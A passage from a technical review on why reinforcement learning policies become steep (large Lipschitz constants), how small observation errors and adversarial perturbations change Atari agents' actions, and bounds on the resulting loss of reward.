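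This is fairly direct evidence from reinforcement learning that fitting noisy targets goes together with steepness. But the measurement covers only the encoder, and a steep encoder doesn't always produce a steep policy. Cetin and colleagues also describe low sensitivity as a by-product of stable features, not their defining property. The failure also depended on training an image encoder. An agent that received the robot's joint readings directly earned 79.1 without any shifts.

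Bootstrapping also changes which errors the critic corrects first. The critic learns from the gap between its estimate and its target. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the critic overestimates every state by b. The target is then too high by 0.99b, so the gap is only 0.01b. If the error alternates between +b and −b from one state to the next, the gap is 1.99b, or 199 times larger. The critic therefore learns the sharp differences between successive states long before it learns their overall level. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this tendency. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) contrasts it with training on the rewards that actually follow, which gives equal weight to every kind of error.

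Neural networks tend to learn functions that vary smoothly with the observation, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* describes this tendency as opposing the effect of bootstrapping. It also shows that early training can do lasting damage, since networks trained first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function interpolated badly between the training states. The theory defines roughness by how values vary over the decision process, so roughness implies a large Lipschitz constant only when successive observations are also close together, as they often are when time steps are short.

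### Changing targets and deeper networks

A policy's training targets keep changing as the agent improves, so reinforcement learning resembles continual learning, in which a network trains on one task after another. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that weight norms grow with the square root of the number of steps in large-scale self-supervised training, and that similar growth occurs in continual learning for as long as the network can still learn. A layer's spectral norm is at least its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its rank, so the spectral norm must eventually grow at the same rate.

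Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that each layer's Jacobian norm grows too, but this doesn't follow for ReLU networks. Their lower bound on the Jacobian norm is the layer's spectral norm times the smallest slope among its units, and that slope is 0 whenever any unit is off. Larger weights can therefore make a layer steeper, but they don't have to.

They also report that keeping each layer's largest singular value close to 1 can improve soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. This is evidence that controlling the weights helps the agent learn, but it doesn't show how steep the policy would otherwise have become.

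In actor-critic training, a steep critic can also destabilise the actor. The actor's weights θ change according to

∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂a · ∂a/∂θ,

and the size of ∂Q/∂a can reach the critic's Lipschitz constant with respect to the action. As the critic gets deeper, more layers multiply together and this factor can explode. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, propose this as the reason why large networks often fail in reinforcement learning.

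They started from an image-based agent whose actor and critic each had two hidden layers after the encoder. They replaced these with deeper networks containing normalisation and skip connections, which usually make deep networks easier to train. Across 15 control tasks, performance often fell, sometimes catastrophically. They then examined one failing task, in which the agent must swing up a pole attached to a cart. The larger critic's training loss rose sharply, whereas overfitting should have made it lower than the small critic's. The gradients of both large networks, especially the actor's, grew and spiked during training.

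Bjorck and colleagues then limited the spectral norm of most layers, and the deep networks trained stably. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Gogianu and colleagues used the same technique on game-playing agents and recovered most of its benefit by changing only the size of the weight updates, without constraining the network's function. The technique may therefore help optimisation without making the network much smoother.

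The gradients that Bjorck and colleagues plotted are also derivatives with respect to the weights, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends on derivatives with respect to the input. For plain feedforward networks, Gamba and colleagues prove that the average squared input gradient is at most a multiple of the average squared weight gradient. Large weight gradients therefore don't show that average sensitivity to the input is high, although small ones can rule that out.

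### Reward puts no price on steepness

Ordinary training scores a policy only on the observations it receives. If a sensor reports only multiples of 0.1, the policies a = x and a = x + 0.5 sin(20πx) give the same action at every possible reading, so they earn the same reward. At those readings, the first policy has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of about 32. If the sensor later drifts by 0.02, the first policy's action changes by 0.02 and the second's by about 0.5.

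This argument explains why training may fail to remove steepness, but not where the steepness comes from. Without one of the other causes, a network would probably learn something closer to the smooth policy.

Exploration may be one cause of large local Lipschitz constants. During training, agents usually add random noise to the policy's output to discover better actions. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) argues that policies tend to fit this rapidly varying noise, which makes their control signals jittery. For example, if noise happens to change an action just before a high reward, training makes the changed action more likely in that state, even if the change didn't contribute to the reward.

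Jitter, in which consecutive actions differ greatly although the state has hardly changed, can be evidence of a steep policy. In *LipsNet*, Song, Duan and colleagues (2023) attribute this action fluctuation to the high Lipschitz constants of actor networks. For a deterministic policy, the change in action divided by the change in state between any two consecutive steps is a lower bound on the constant, so no special test is needed. If the policy samples its actions, the sampling alone can cause jitter, so the mean actions have to be compared instead.

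### Measurements during reinforcement learning

Few studies track a policy's Jacobian norm over training. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) does so for a vision system that processes an image through a series of glimpses, each sharp at the centre and blurred towards the edge. After each glimpse, a policy scores 4,096 locations and chooses where to look next. It earns reward when the new glimpse improves the system's answer. *FoAViS* reports the norm on ImageNet at the first and last epochs (rounds of training) for two versions of the system, only one of which let the policy's training signal change the vision and memory layers beneath it.

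| Can the policy's signal change the layers beneath? | First epoch | Last epoch | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 137 | 22,982 | about 170 times |
| No | 50 | 1,063 | about 21 times |

The figures are medians over 32 images and three decisions per image. Hassler and colleagues' derivation shows one way the growth could continue. When a chosen location turns out better than average, the update raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the policy gave it. The increase shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so the gaps between scores can keep growing, much as they do in a classifier trained on cross-entropy. Hassler and colleagues leave open exactly why their policies became so sharp.

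The reported Jacobian measures the policy's sensitivity to the system's memory features, not to the image. If training made those features ten times smaller, the Jacobian norm could grow tenfold without any change in the policy's sensitivity to the image. The final part of the policy did become much steeper with respect to its own inputs, but the whole system's sensitivity to the image was not measured.

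*Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counted how many times a fixed trajectory crosses from one linear region of a ReLU policy to another. The count rose moderately and gradually during training. More regions allow a more complicated function, but not necessarily a steeper one. For example, the function 100x has a single linear region and a slope of 100.

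*Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents and its Policy Regularization Application* (2019) examined the condition number of policies' Jacobians, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. Policies that earned more reward generally had lower condition numbers, often from the first training steps, although the pattern was unclear for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The condition number doesn't track growth in the Lipschitz constant, because multiplying a policy's output by 10 makes the Lipschitz constant 10 times larger but leaves the ratio unchanged.

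More often, researchers measure a policy only after training, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the steepness training produced. Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on simplified Atari games, took the best checkpoint for each combination of game and network, and recorded the largest gradient of the Q-value over 100,000 steps of play. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) compared a million pairs of observations and found that the maximum ratio of feature distance to observation distance was larger for an ordinary agent than for one trained on blended observations. *Reinforcement learning-based estimation for partial differential equations* (2023) sampled the Jacobian norms of trained policies along trajectories of simulated fluid flows. Barbara and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 738 for an unconstrained Pong network.

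## How does a large constant let a small observation error change the chosen action?

When a robot controller outputs its action directly, an observation error can change the action without having to cross a threshold. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, an error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε. With L = 5 and an error of 0.02, the torques of a robot with twelve joints change by at most 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. A change of 0.1 could fall entirely on one joint or be spread evenly, at about 0.03 per joint.

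A greedy policy picks the highest-scoring action. Most small errors don't change its choice, but an error does if it is large enough to give another action the highest score. If a policy instead samples its actions at random, an error changes the probability of each action.

### The margin rule

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) defines the robust radius of a greedy policy at a state as the size of the smallest observation change that changes the action it chooses. The Lipschitz constant and the margin m between the two best scores together give a lower bound on this radius.

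Suppose we measure changes in the scores in the ℓ∞ norm, so that no score moves by more than Lε. In the worst case, the best score falls by Lε while the second best rises by Lε. The gap then shrinks by 2Lε, so the choice can't change as long as

ε < m / (2L).

The ℓ2 norm instead limits how far the whole list of scores moves. If the best score falls by a and a rival rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². The sum a + b is largest when the two are equal, where it comes to √2 · Lε. The choice therefore can't change as long as

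ε < m / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this version for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For the same network and input norm, L is at least as large when we measure the scores in ℓ2 as when we measure them in ℓ∞, so this version does not necessarily allow a larger error than the ℓ∞ version, although it appears to.

Nie and colleagues' theorem is the case L = 1. The layers of their policy network, SortRL, keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 when inputs and scores are both measured in ℓ∞, so the policy's robust radius is at least m/2 at every state.

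A local constant is also enough if it covers every observation the error could produce. If L holds within distance r of the true observation, an error smaller than both r and m/(2L) cannot change the chosen action.

### A robust state and a fragile state

In a simple game, x is the height of a ball relative to the player's paddle. A network gives "up" a score of 5x and "down" a score of −5x, so L = 5 with the scores measured in ℓ∞. The sensor's height reading is 0.02 too low.

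| | True height 0.4 | True height 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for up and down | 2 and −2 | 0.05 and −0.05 |
| Margin | 4 | 0.1 |
| Robust radius | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Scores after the error | 1.9 and −1.9 | −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Chosen move | Still up | Switches to down |

The network is equally steep at both heights. The policy is fragile at 0.01 because the margin there is forty times smaller, so the error is twice the robust radius.

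The rule gives the exact radius here because the two scores change in opposite directions. Scores often rise and fall together, and then the radius it gives is too small. Suppose one move scores 100x + 1 and the other 100x, because a higher x is better whatever the player does. With L = 100 and m = 1, the rule guarantees the choice only for errors below 0.005, but no error can change it.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also bound the differences between scores, which avoids this problem. In most networks, the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the same features. If those features have a Lipschitz constant L_f, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for two moves, an error changes the gap between their scores by at most L_f · ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ε. In the last example, the only feature is x and both weights are 100, so the gap can't change. This bound may suit Q-values particularly well, since they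 all depend on how good the current state is.

Even this version can fall far short of the true robust radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues applied it to a small, ordinarily trained image classifier and compared the certified radius with the smallest successful attack they found. The median certified radius was 0.012 in the ℓ2 norm, while the median attack was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimate that their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times too high, which accounts for most of the gap. Using each image's local constant instead of the global one would have gained only another 13%. Both estimates are approximate because they rely on the steepest gradients a search found. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a policy is fragile.

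### Multiplying every score by ten

Multiplying all the scores in the ball game by ten raises L from 5 to 50. The margins also grow tenfold, so m/(2L) stays the same and the policy picks the same move for every reading. Similarly, dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that picks the same moves.

The constant alone therefore doesn't determine how fragile a greedy choice is. A constant of 1 protects the choice only if the margin is large compared with the errors. When Nie and colleagues train SortRL, they multiply the scores by a learned number because their loss function works best with scores on a suitable scale. They note that this scaling doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

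If the Lipschitz constant grows during training but the margins between action values grow just as fast, a greedy policy's action is no easier to change with a small observation error at the end than at the start.

### Policies that draw their actions at random

The scale of the scores matters when a softmax turns them into probabilities. We can measure the effect of an observation error by the total variation distance between the old and new probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. This distance is also the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. If the probability of "up" falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and that of "down" rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the distance is 0.1.

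Let d = Lε be the most that any score can move. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the score changes matter, and these are at most 2d. Now imagine sliding the scores gradually from their old values to their new ones. If δ is the total change in one action's score and p is its current probability, that probability changes at the rate

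p · (δ − μ),

where μ is the average of all the score changes, weighted by the current probabilities. An action gains probability if its score rises by more than this average. The total variation distance can grow no faster than half the average distance between δ and μ. All the score changes lie in an interval of length 2d, so this average distance is at most d. The total variation distance is therefore at most d/2, or Lε/2.

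*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a sharper limit, tanh(d/2), which is never above d/2.

| Largest score change d | Simple limit d/2 | Sharper limit tanh(d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.96 |

At d = 4, the simple limit is useless, because a total variation distance can't exceed 1. A policy with two actions can reach the sharper limit. In the ball game at height 0.01, the error moves each score by 0.1, and a softmax policy's probability of "up" falls from 0.525 to 0.475. If we multiply the scores by ten, each score moves by 1 and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. A greedy policy would switch from "up" to "down" in both cases. At height 0.4, with the original scores, the softmax policy's probability of "up" falls only from 0.982 to 0.978.

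The same proof shows that each probability can change by at most a factor of e²ᵈ. This bound is useful when a rare action is dangerous. With d = 0.1, an action's probability can rise from 0.001 to at most about 0.0012.

If a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, the error shifts the mean by at most Lε in the ℓ2 norm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is then at most (Lε)²/(2σ²). The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, a standard inequality that Nie and colleagues use in their own proofs. This gives a limit of

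Lε / (2σ).

When the mean shifts by exactly σ, for example, the limit is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.38.

The total variation distance does not measure how far apart the actions are. If a motor's torque has a spread of 0.01 and an error shifts its mean by 0.02, the distance is large, at 0.68, even though the torque has typically changed by only 0.02. For a physical system, Lε is often more informative.

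### Attacks as estimates of the local constant

Suppose an attacker can add any perturbation v of size at most ε to the observation x, and wants to change the policy's output as much as possible. The attacker has to maximise

‖π(x + v) − π(x)‖.

Barbara and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as calculating the local Lipschitz constant. Dividing the largest change by the size of v gives a lower bound on the constant, and the bound is close when ε is very small.

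An attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the action most, while estimating the Lipschitz constant requires the one with the largest ratio of action change to perturbation size. For larger ε, these can be different perturbations. For the policy tanh(200x) at x = 0, a perturbation of 0.001 gives a ratio of 197, close to the constant of 200. A perturbation of 0.1 changes the action far more but gives a ratio of only 10, because the action has reached its limit.

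The margin rule also implies that if an error of size ε changes a greedy policy's action at a state with margin m, the local Lipschitz constant must be at least m/(2ε).

The simplest attacks use the gradient, which shows how the output responds to each pixel. For a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the best attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If an image has 10,000 pixels with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the attack raises the score by 100ε, even though each pixel contributes only 0.01ε.

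The fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a deep network by treating the network as linear near the current image. It needs only one gradient calculation. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and shrinking the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit.

### The first attacks on trained agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C, and attacked up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm. Each policy received the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The attack altered every frame to make the policy's highest-ranked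 move less likely.

In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, cut the agent's score by half or more. Wherever such a change altered a greedy choice, the reversed margin rule implies that the local Lipschitz constant was at least 500 times the margin.

A change this small disappears when a computer stores the image with 256 grey levels, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the system after the camera has recorded the image. Huang and colleagues also tried attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. These did the most damage for the same total change. In one example from Pong, the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

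Perturbations that Huang and colleagues calculated for one policy also worked on others trained for the same game, so the attacker didn't need access to the target policy's weights. The perturbations did less damage when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but in most games they still lowered the score substantially.

Independently, Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, reported that very small perturbations easily fooled an A3C agent playing Pong.

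By the margin rule, a choice is easiest to change when two moves are nearly tied, but the agent then expects about the same reward from either move, so changing the choice usually reduces its reward only slightly. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) therefore attacked when the agent had a strong preference, which they measured as the difference in probability between its most and least preferred moves. In Pong, this is typically when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

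"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games. At each chosen step, the attack searched for a perturbation that would make the agent's least preferred action its most preferred. It aimed to keep every pixel change below 0.007, or less than two grey levels. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step. The networks' outputs therefore changed steeply enough with the input for tiny perturbations to overturn even strong preferences between actions.

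Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents to states chosen by the attacker. They trained a network to predict future frames and used it to plan a sequence of moves leading to the target. At each step, they perturbed the image so that the agent would make the next planned move. For targets less than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predicted frames were less accurate. The weaker results there therefore don't show that the agents in these two games were less sensitive.

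Huang and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable than A3C on Pong, whereas Lin and colleagues found DQN more vulnerable in most games but not in Pong. The two groups used different attacks, and neither measured Lipschitz constants or margins, so we can't tell whether the policies differed in steepness.

### Why random noise does less

An attack can change a score much more than sensor noise of the same size, because the attacker chooses the direction of each pixel's change so that the effects add up. With 10,000 pixel weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the best attack raised a linear score by 100ε. If a coin toss sets the direction of each pixel's change instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε.

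For a linear score with n inputs, a random perturbation of the inputs typically has about 1/√n of the effect of the worst perturbation with the same ℓ2 length. Choosing the worst direction therefore increases the effect much more for a policy that takes images as input than for a controller with four sensor readings, where a random error typically has about half the worst possible effect.

Barbara and colleagues report figures that fit this pattern. Their ordinary Pong networks started losing when uniform random noise reached a size of 18.7, or when an attack reached 0.38 in the ℓ∞ norm. They don't state how they measured the noise, but if 18.7 is the most that each pixel could change, the noise had to be about 49 times larger than the attack to have the same effect.

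### Sensitive directions shared across states and games

An attack usually calculates a new perturbation for every frame. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, investigated whether a single direction could work in many states, and even in different games. Korkmaz calls a direction highly sensitive if a small push along it greatly reduces the agent's reward while a random push of the same length does not. The definition uses reward because a changed action isn't necessarily worse.

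A linear policy shows how states can share a sensitive direction. It scores each action by the dot product of the observation and that action's weight vector. Adding a small multiple of action b's weight vector to the observation raises b's score, and the other scores rise by less if the weight vectors point in sufficiently different directions. Action b's gain over each other action is the same in every state, and a large enough multiple makes the policy choose b in all of them.

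Korkmaz tested deep networks trained with double DQN on six Atari games. In each experiment, Korkmaz picked a random state, found a small perturbation that changed the agent's action there, and scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length. Random Gaussian noise of this length had almost no effect on the score. Korkmaz then added the scaled perturbation to every frame of a separate episode, in either the same game or a different one.

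The table gives the average impact over ten episodes. An impact of 0 means the agent scored as well as usual, and 1 means it scored as badly as if it had chosen the worst action in every state. Korkmaz found perturbations with the Carlini–Wagner attack and an elastic-net attack, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game | Random noise | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, another game | Carlini–Wagner, same game | Carlini–Wagner, another game |
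|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A single perturbation from the elastic-net attack did far more damage than noise in every game, even when it came from a different game. The Carlini–Wagner results are less consistent, since perturbations from another game did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Some sensitive directions clearly carry over between games, but not every direction that changes the action in one state does.

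In JamesBond, one fixed elastic-net perturbation had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for perturbations recalculated for every frame. The recalculated perturbations pushed the agent towards different actions in different frames, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the actions that the fixed perturbation changed became the same action, and the agent got stuck.

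Korkmaz also tested perturbations calculated for ordinary agents on agents trained to resist observation perturbations. When both agents played the same game, the perturbations had an impact of 1.00 in Pong, 0.76 in BankHeist and 0.40 in RoadRunner. Perturbations calculated for an ordinary CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 0.66 on the resistant Pong agent and 0.55 on the resistant RoadRunner agent.

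Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions come from the games themselves, which contain patterns that are useful for choosing actions but easy to alter with tiny changes. This would explain why agents trained in different ways share these directions. However, all the agents used versions of DQN to learn Atari games from images, so the shared directions could also come partly from how these networks process images.

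## How much can a changed action cost over a whole episode?

If an observation error changes one action and the policy acts on correct readings afterwards, the expected loss in discounted return is the Q-value of the intended action minus the Q-value of the action taken. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted return lies between −100 and 100, since 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no error can reduce it by more than 200.

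When the errors continue, an exact formula gives the total discounted reward lost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses it to compare two policies, which here are the same network with and without false readings. At each state, the gap is the value of acting as intended minus the Q-value of the action that the false reading produces. The total loss is the average gap over the states that the agent visits while under attack, with later states weighted less, divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and an average gap of 0.05, the agent loses 5.

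The formula requires the true Q-values and the states visited under attack, which we rarely know, so most of the theory is about finding upper limits on the loss.

### A decision process with false readings

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP for this purpose. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent in its environment. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν. When the true state is s, the adversary reports a state ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed readings, such as all readings within ε of s. The policy draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state still depend on s. The adversary's rule is fixed and depends only on the current state.

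Finding the worst adversary for a given policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's actions are the false readings it gives the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. In a problem with a few states, a simple iterative calculation gives the policy's exact value under the worst attack.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state game. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state, and state 3 leads back to state 1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. All other choices give no reward. The adversary may report any state to the agent, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

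| Policy | Value without attack | Value under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 from state 1, 100 from states 2 and 3 | The same |
| Always move | About 33 | The same |

The first policy is the best one when readings are correct. The adversary makes its every action wrong by reporting state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is anywhere else. The other three policies ignore the observation, so their Lipschitz constant is 0 and the adversary cannot change their actions, but they earn less from at least one starting state.

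Under attack, no policy in this game is best from every starting state. To secure 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay, whichever state is reported. If it ever left when state 1 was reported, the adversary could report state 1 to make it leave state 2 or 3. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

### An upper limit on the lost value

Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any reading the adversary could report instead. Zhang and colleagues state that, from every starting state,

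lost value ≤ α · D, with α = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, α is 19,802.

This constant is slightly too small. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies a theorem by Achiam and colleagues, which limits the difference in reward between two policies by a sum of two terms. Achiam and colleagues divide the first term by 1 − γ, and Zhang and colleagues leave this division out. Restoring it gives

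α = 2R_max / (1 − γ)²,

or 20,000 in the example. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, quote the same constant from earlier work on policies that imitate an expert.

A short argument leads to the corrected constant directly. Run two copies of the agent from the same state, one with true readings and one with false readings, and match their random draws so that they choose different actions as rarely as possible. While the copies are in the same state, they choose differently with probability at most D per step. By step t, counting from 0, the probability that they have ever chosen differently is therefore at most (t + 1)D. Until they do, they earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards can differ by at most 2R_max per step. The expected loss is at most

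2R_max · D · (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = 2R_max · D / (1 − γ)².

A task with an irreversible mistake comes very close to this limit. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step until its first wrong action, then −1 on that step and every later one. The policy never errs on true readings but errs with probability D at each step when the readings are false.

| D | Actual loss | Corrected limit |
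|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1998 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 18.2 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100.5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 183.5 | 2,000 |

In the first row, the published constant gives an upper bound of 0.1980 on the loss, but the actual loss is larger. The difference hardly matters in practice, but no constant smaller than the corrected one can hold for every task.

The limit is still weak. Since no loss can exceed 200, it is useful only when D is below 0.01. For a softmax policy whose scores have Lipschitz constant L, D is at most Lε/2, so Lε has to be below 0.02. If errors can reach 0.001, L has to be below 20. The limit also covers tasks where one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, so it can greatly overstate the loss in a task where the agent can recover.

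The limit on the loss is weak partly because it uses the largest distance over all states. The theorem by Achiam and colleagues allows us to use the average distance over the states that the policy visits without an attack instead. Suppose false readings change the action probabilities by 0.5 in states that make up 1% of these visits, after discounting, and by nothing elsewhere. The average distance is then 0.005, which gives a limit of 100, while the largest distance of 0.5 gives a useless limit of 10,000.

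Zhang and colleagues used their theorem to justify a training penalty that keeps the action probabilities similar for similar readings. The exact value of α matters little for that purpose.

For a deterministic policy, the distance at each state is 0 if no allowed reading changes the action and 1 otherwise. Nie and colleagues use this case to show that a policy whose robust radius is larger than ε at every state loses no value. However, if a false reading changes a motor's torque by just 0.0001, the distance is 1 and the limit is 20,000. A useful limit for robot controllers must account for how much the action changes.

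### How a difference grows from step to step

A false reading that slightly changes a torque puts the robot in a slightly different state at the next step. The policy then receives a different observation, so the next torque changes too. The policy and the environment form a closed loop, in which each one's output feeds the other's input.

Suppose the environment is deterministic and the next state is f(s, a). Let L_s and L_a be numbers such that

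‖f(s, a) − f(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L_s‖s − s′‖ + L_a‖a − a′‖.

L_s limits how much the environment stretches a difference in state when the action is the same, and L_a limits how much a difference in action moves the next state. Now compare two runs of the same policy whose states differ by d_t at step t. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L, its actions differ by at most L · d_t, so

d_{t+1} ≤ (L_s + L_a L) · d_t.

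The upper bound on the difference can therefore grow by a factor of L_s + L_a L at every step. With L_s = 1 and L_a = 0.1, it grows over fifty steps as follows.

| Policy's constant L | Largest growth per step | Largest growth in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 117 |
| 10 | 2 | About 10¹⁵ |

One false reading of size ε starts this process by moving the next state by up to L_a L ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the initial displacement is at most 0.0001, and fifty steps later it is at most about 0.012. With L = 10, the upper bound after fifty steps is about 10¹², which is uninformative because no real robot could move that far.

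The recursion uses the size of each effect but ignores its direction. For example, a system whose next state is s + 0.1a has these values of L_s and L_a. The policy a = 10s pushes the state away from zero, so differences between two runs double at each step, as the recursion allows. The policy a = −10s has the same Lipschitz constant, but its next state is s − s = 0, so any difference between two runs disappears in one step.

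Even a constant sensor error does little harm to this second policy. If the sensor always reads too high by e, the state moves to −e and stays there. The policy's Lipschitz constant is 10 and the recursion allows growth by a factor of 10¹⁵, but the displacement is no larger than the sensor error. A large constant therefore allows two runs to separate quickly, but feedback in the right direction brings them together, and some systems need strong feedback to remain stable.

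### When the value changes smoothly with the state

A growing difference in state matters less if the discount factor γ shrinks later rewards faster than the difference grows. If the difference grows by a factor of g per step, its effect on discounted reward changes by a factor of γg per step. When γg is below 1, these effects form a geometric series with a finite sum.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis linked smooth environments to smooth value functions in this way in 2010. Their result, as Maran and colleagues present it, uses one constant L_p for the environment's sensitivity to both state and action, and a constant L_r for the reward. If γL_p(1 + L) < 1, the Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

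L_Q = L_r / (1 − γL_p(1 + L)).

Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta relied on the same condition in 2015. *DeepMDP* (2019) states it for the closed loop, where the policy and environment together must stretch differences by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. In the example with L_s = 1 and L_a = 0.1, the policy's Lipschitz constant L must be below about 0.1 when γ = 0.99, but the limit rises to about 1.1 when γ = 0.9.

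When L_Q is finite, Maran and colleagues can limit the loss according to how far the actions move. They compare an expert with an imitator and measure the difference between their action distributions by the Wasserstein distance. This is the least average distance over which probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two definite actions, it is simply the distance between them. The same proof works for a policy with and without false readings, and since the action moves by at most Lε,

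lost value ≤ L_Q · Lε / (1 − γ).

With L_Q = 2, L = 5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 10. The total variation limit for the same deterministic policy would be 20,000 if any action changed at all. A larger Lipschitz constant for the policy raises the new limit in two ways, because it lets the action move farther and also increases L_Q.

Few control problems satisfy the condition. Maran and colleagues call it very demanding and often unrealistic, because γ is usually close to 1. L_p would then have to be below 1, which means that any two states must move closer together when the agent takes the same actions in both. Making the policy nearly constant wouldn't remove this requirement, and it would leave the agent with little control. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2023) likewise reports that Q-functions fail to be Lipschitz in many typical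 domains.

An example from Maran and colleagues shows that the environment alone can cause this failure. The state lies between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches either end. Only one action is available, so the policy's constant is 0. With γ = 0.75, the formula gives the value function a constant of 7.27, which is exactly its slope at zero. With γ = 0.9, the product γL_p is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite, so a steep value function is not evidence of a steep policy.

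An optimal policy can also switch abruptly between actions while its value changes smoothly, provided γκ is below 1, where κ is the environment's sensitivity to the state when the action stays the same. *DeepMDP* proves that the value of an optimal policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γκ), and *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) proves the same bound for the optimal Q-function. The bound doesn't depend on the policy's own constant because, from a nearby state, the agent could copy the actions it would have taken from the original one, and acting optimally earns at least as much as copying. This applies only to changes in the true state. If only the agent's reading of the state changes, the policy may choose the wrong action near a switch, and the loss depends on how much worse that action is.

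### Lyapunov exponents of trained policies

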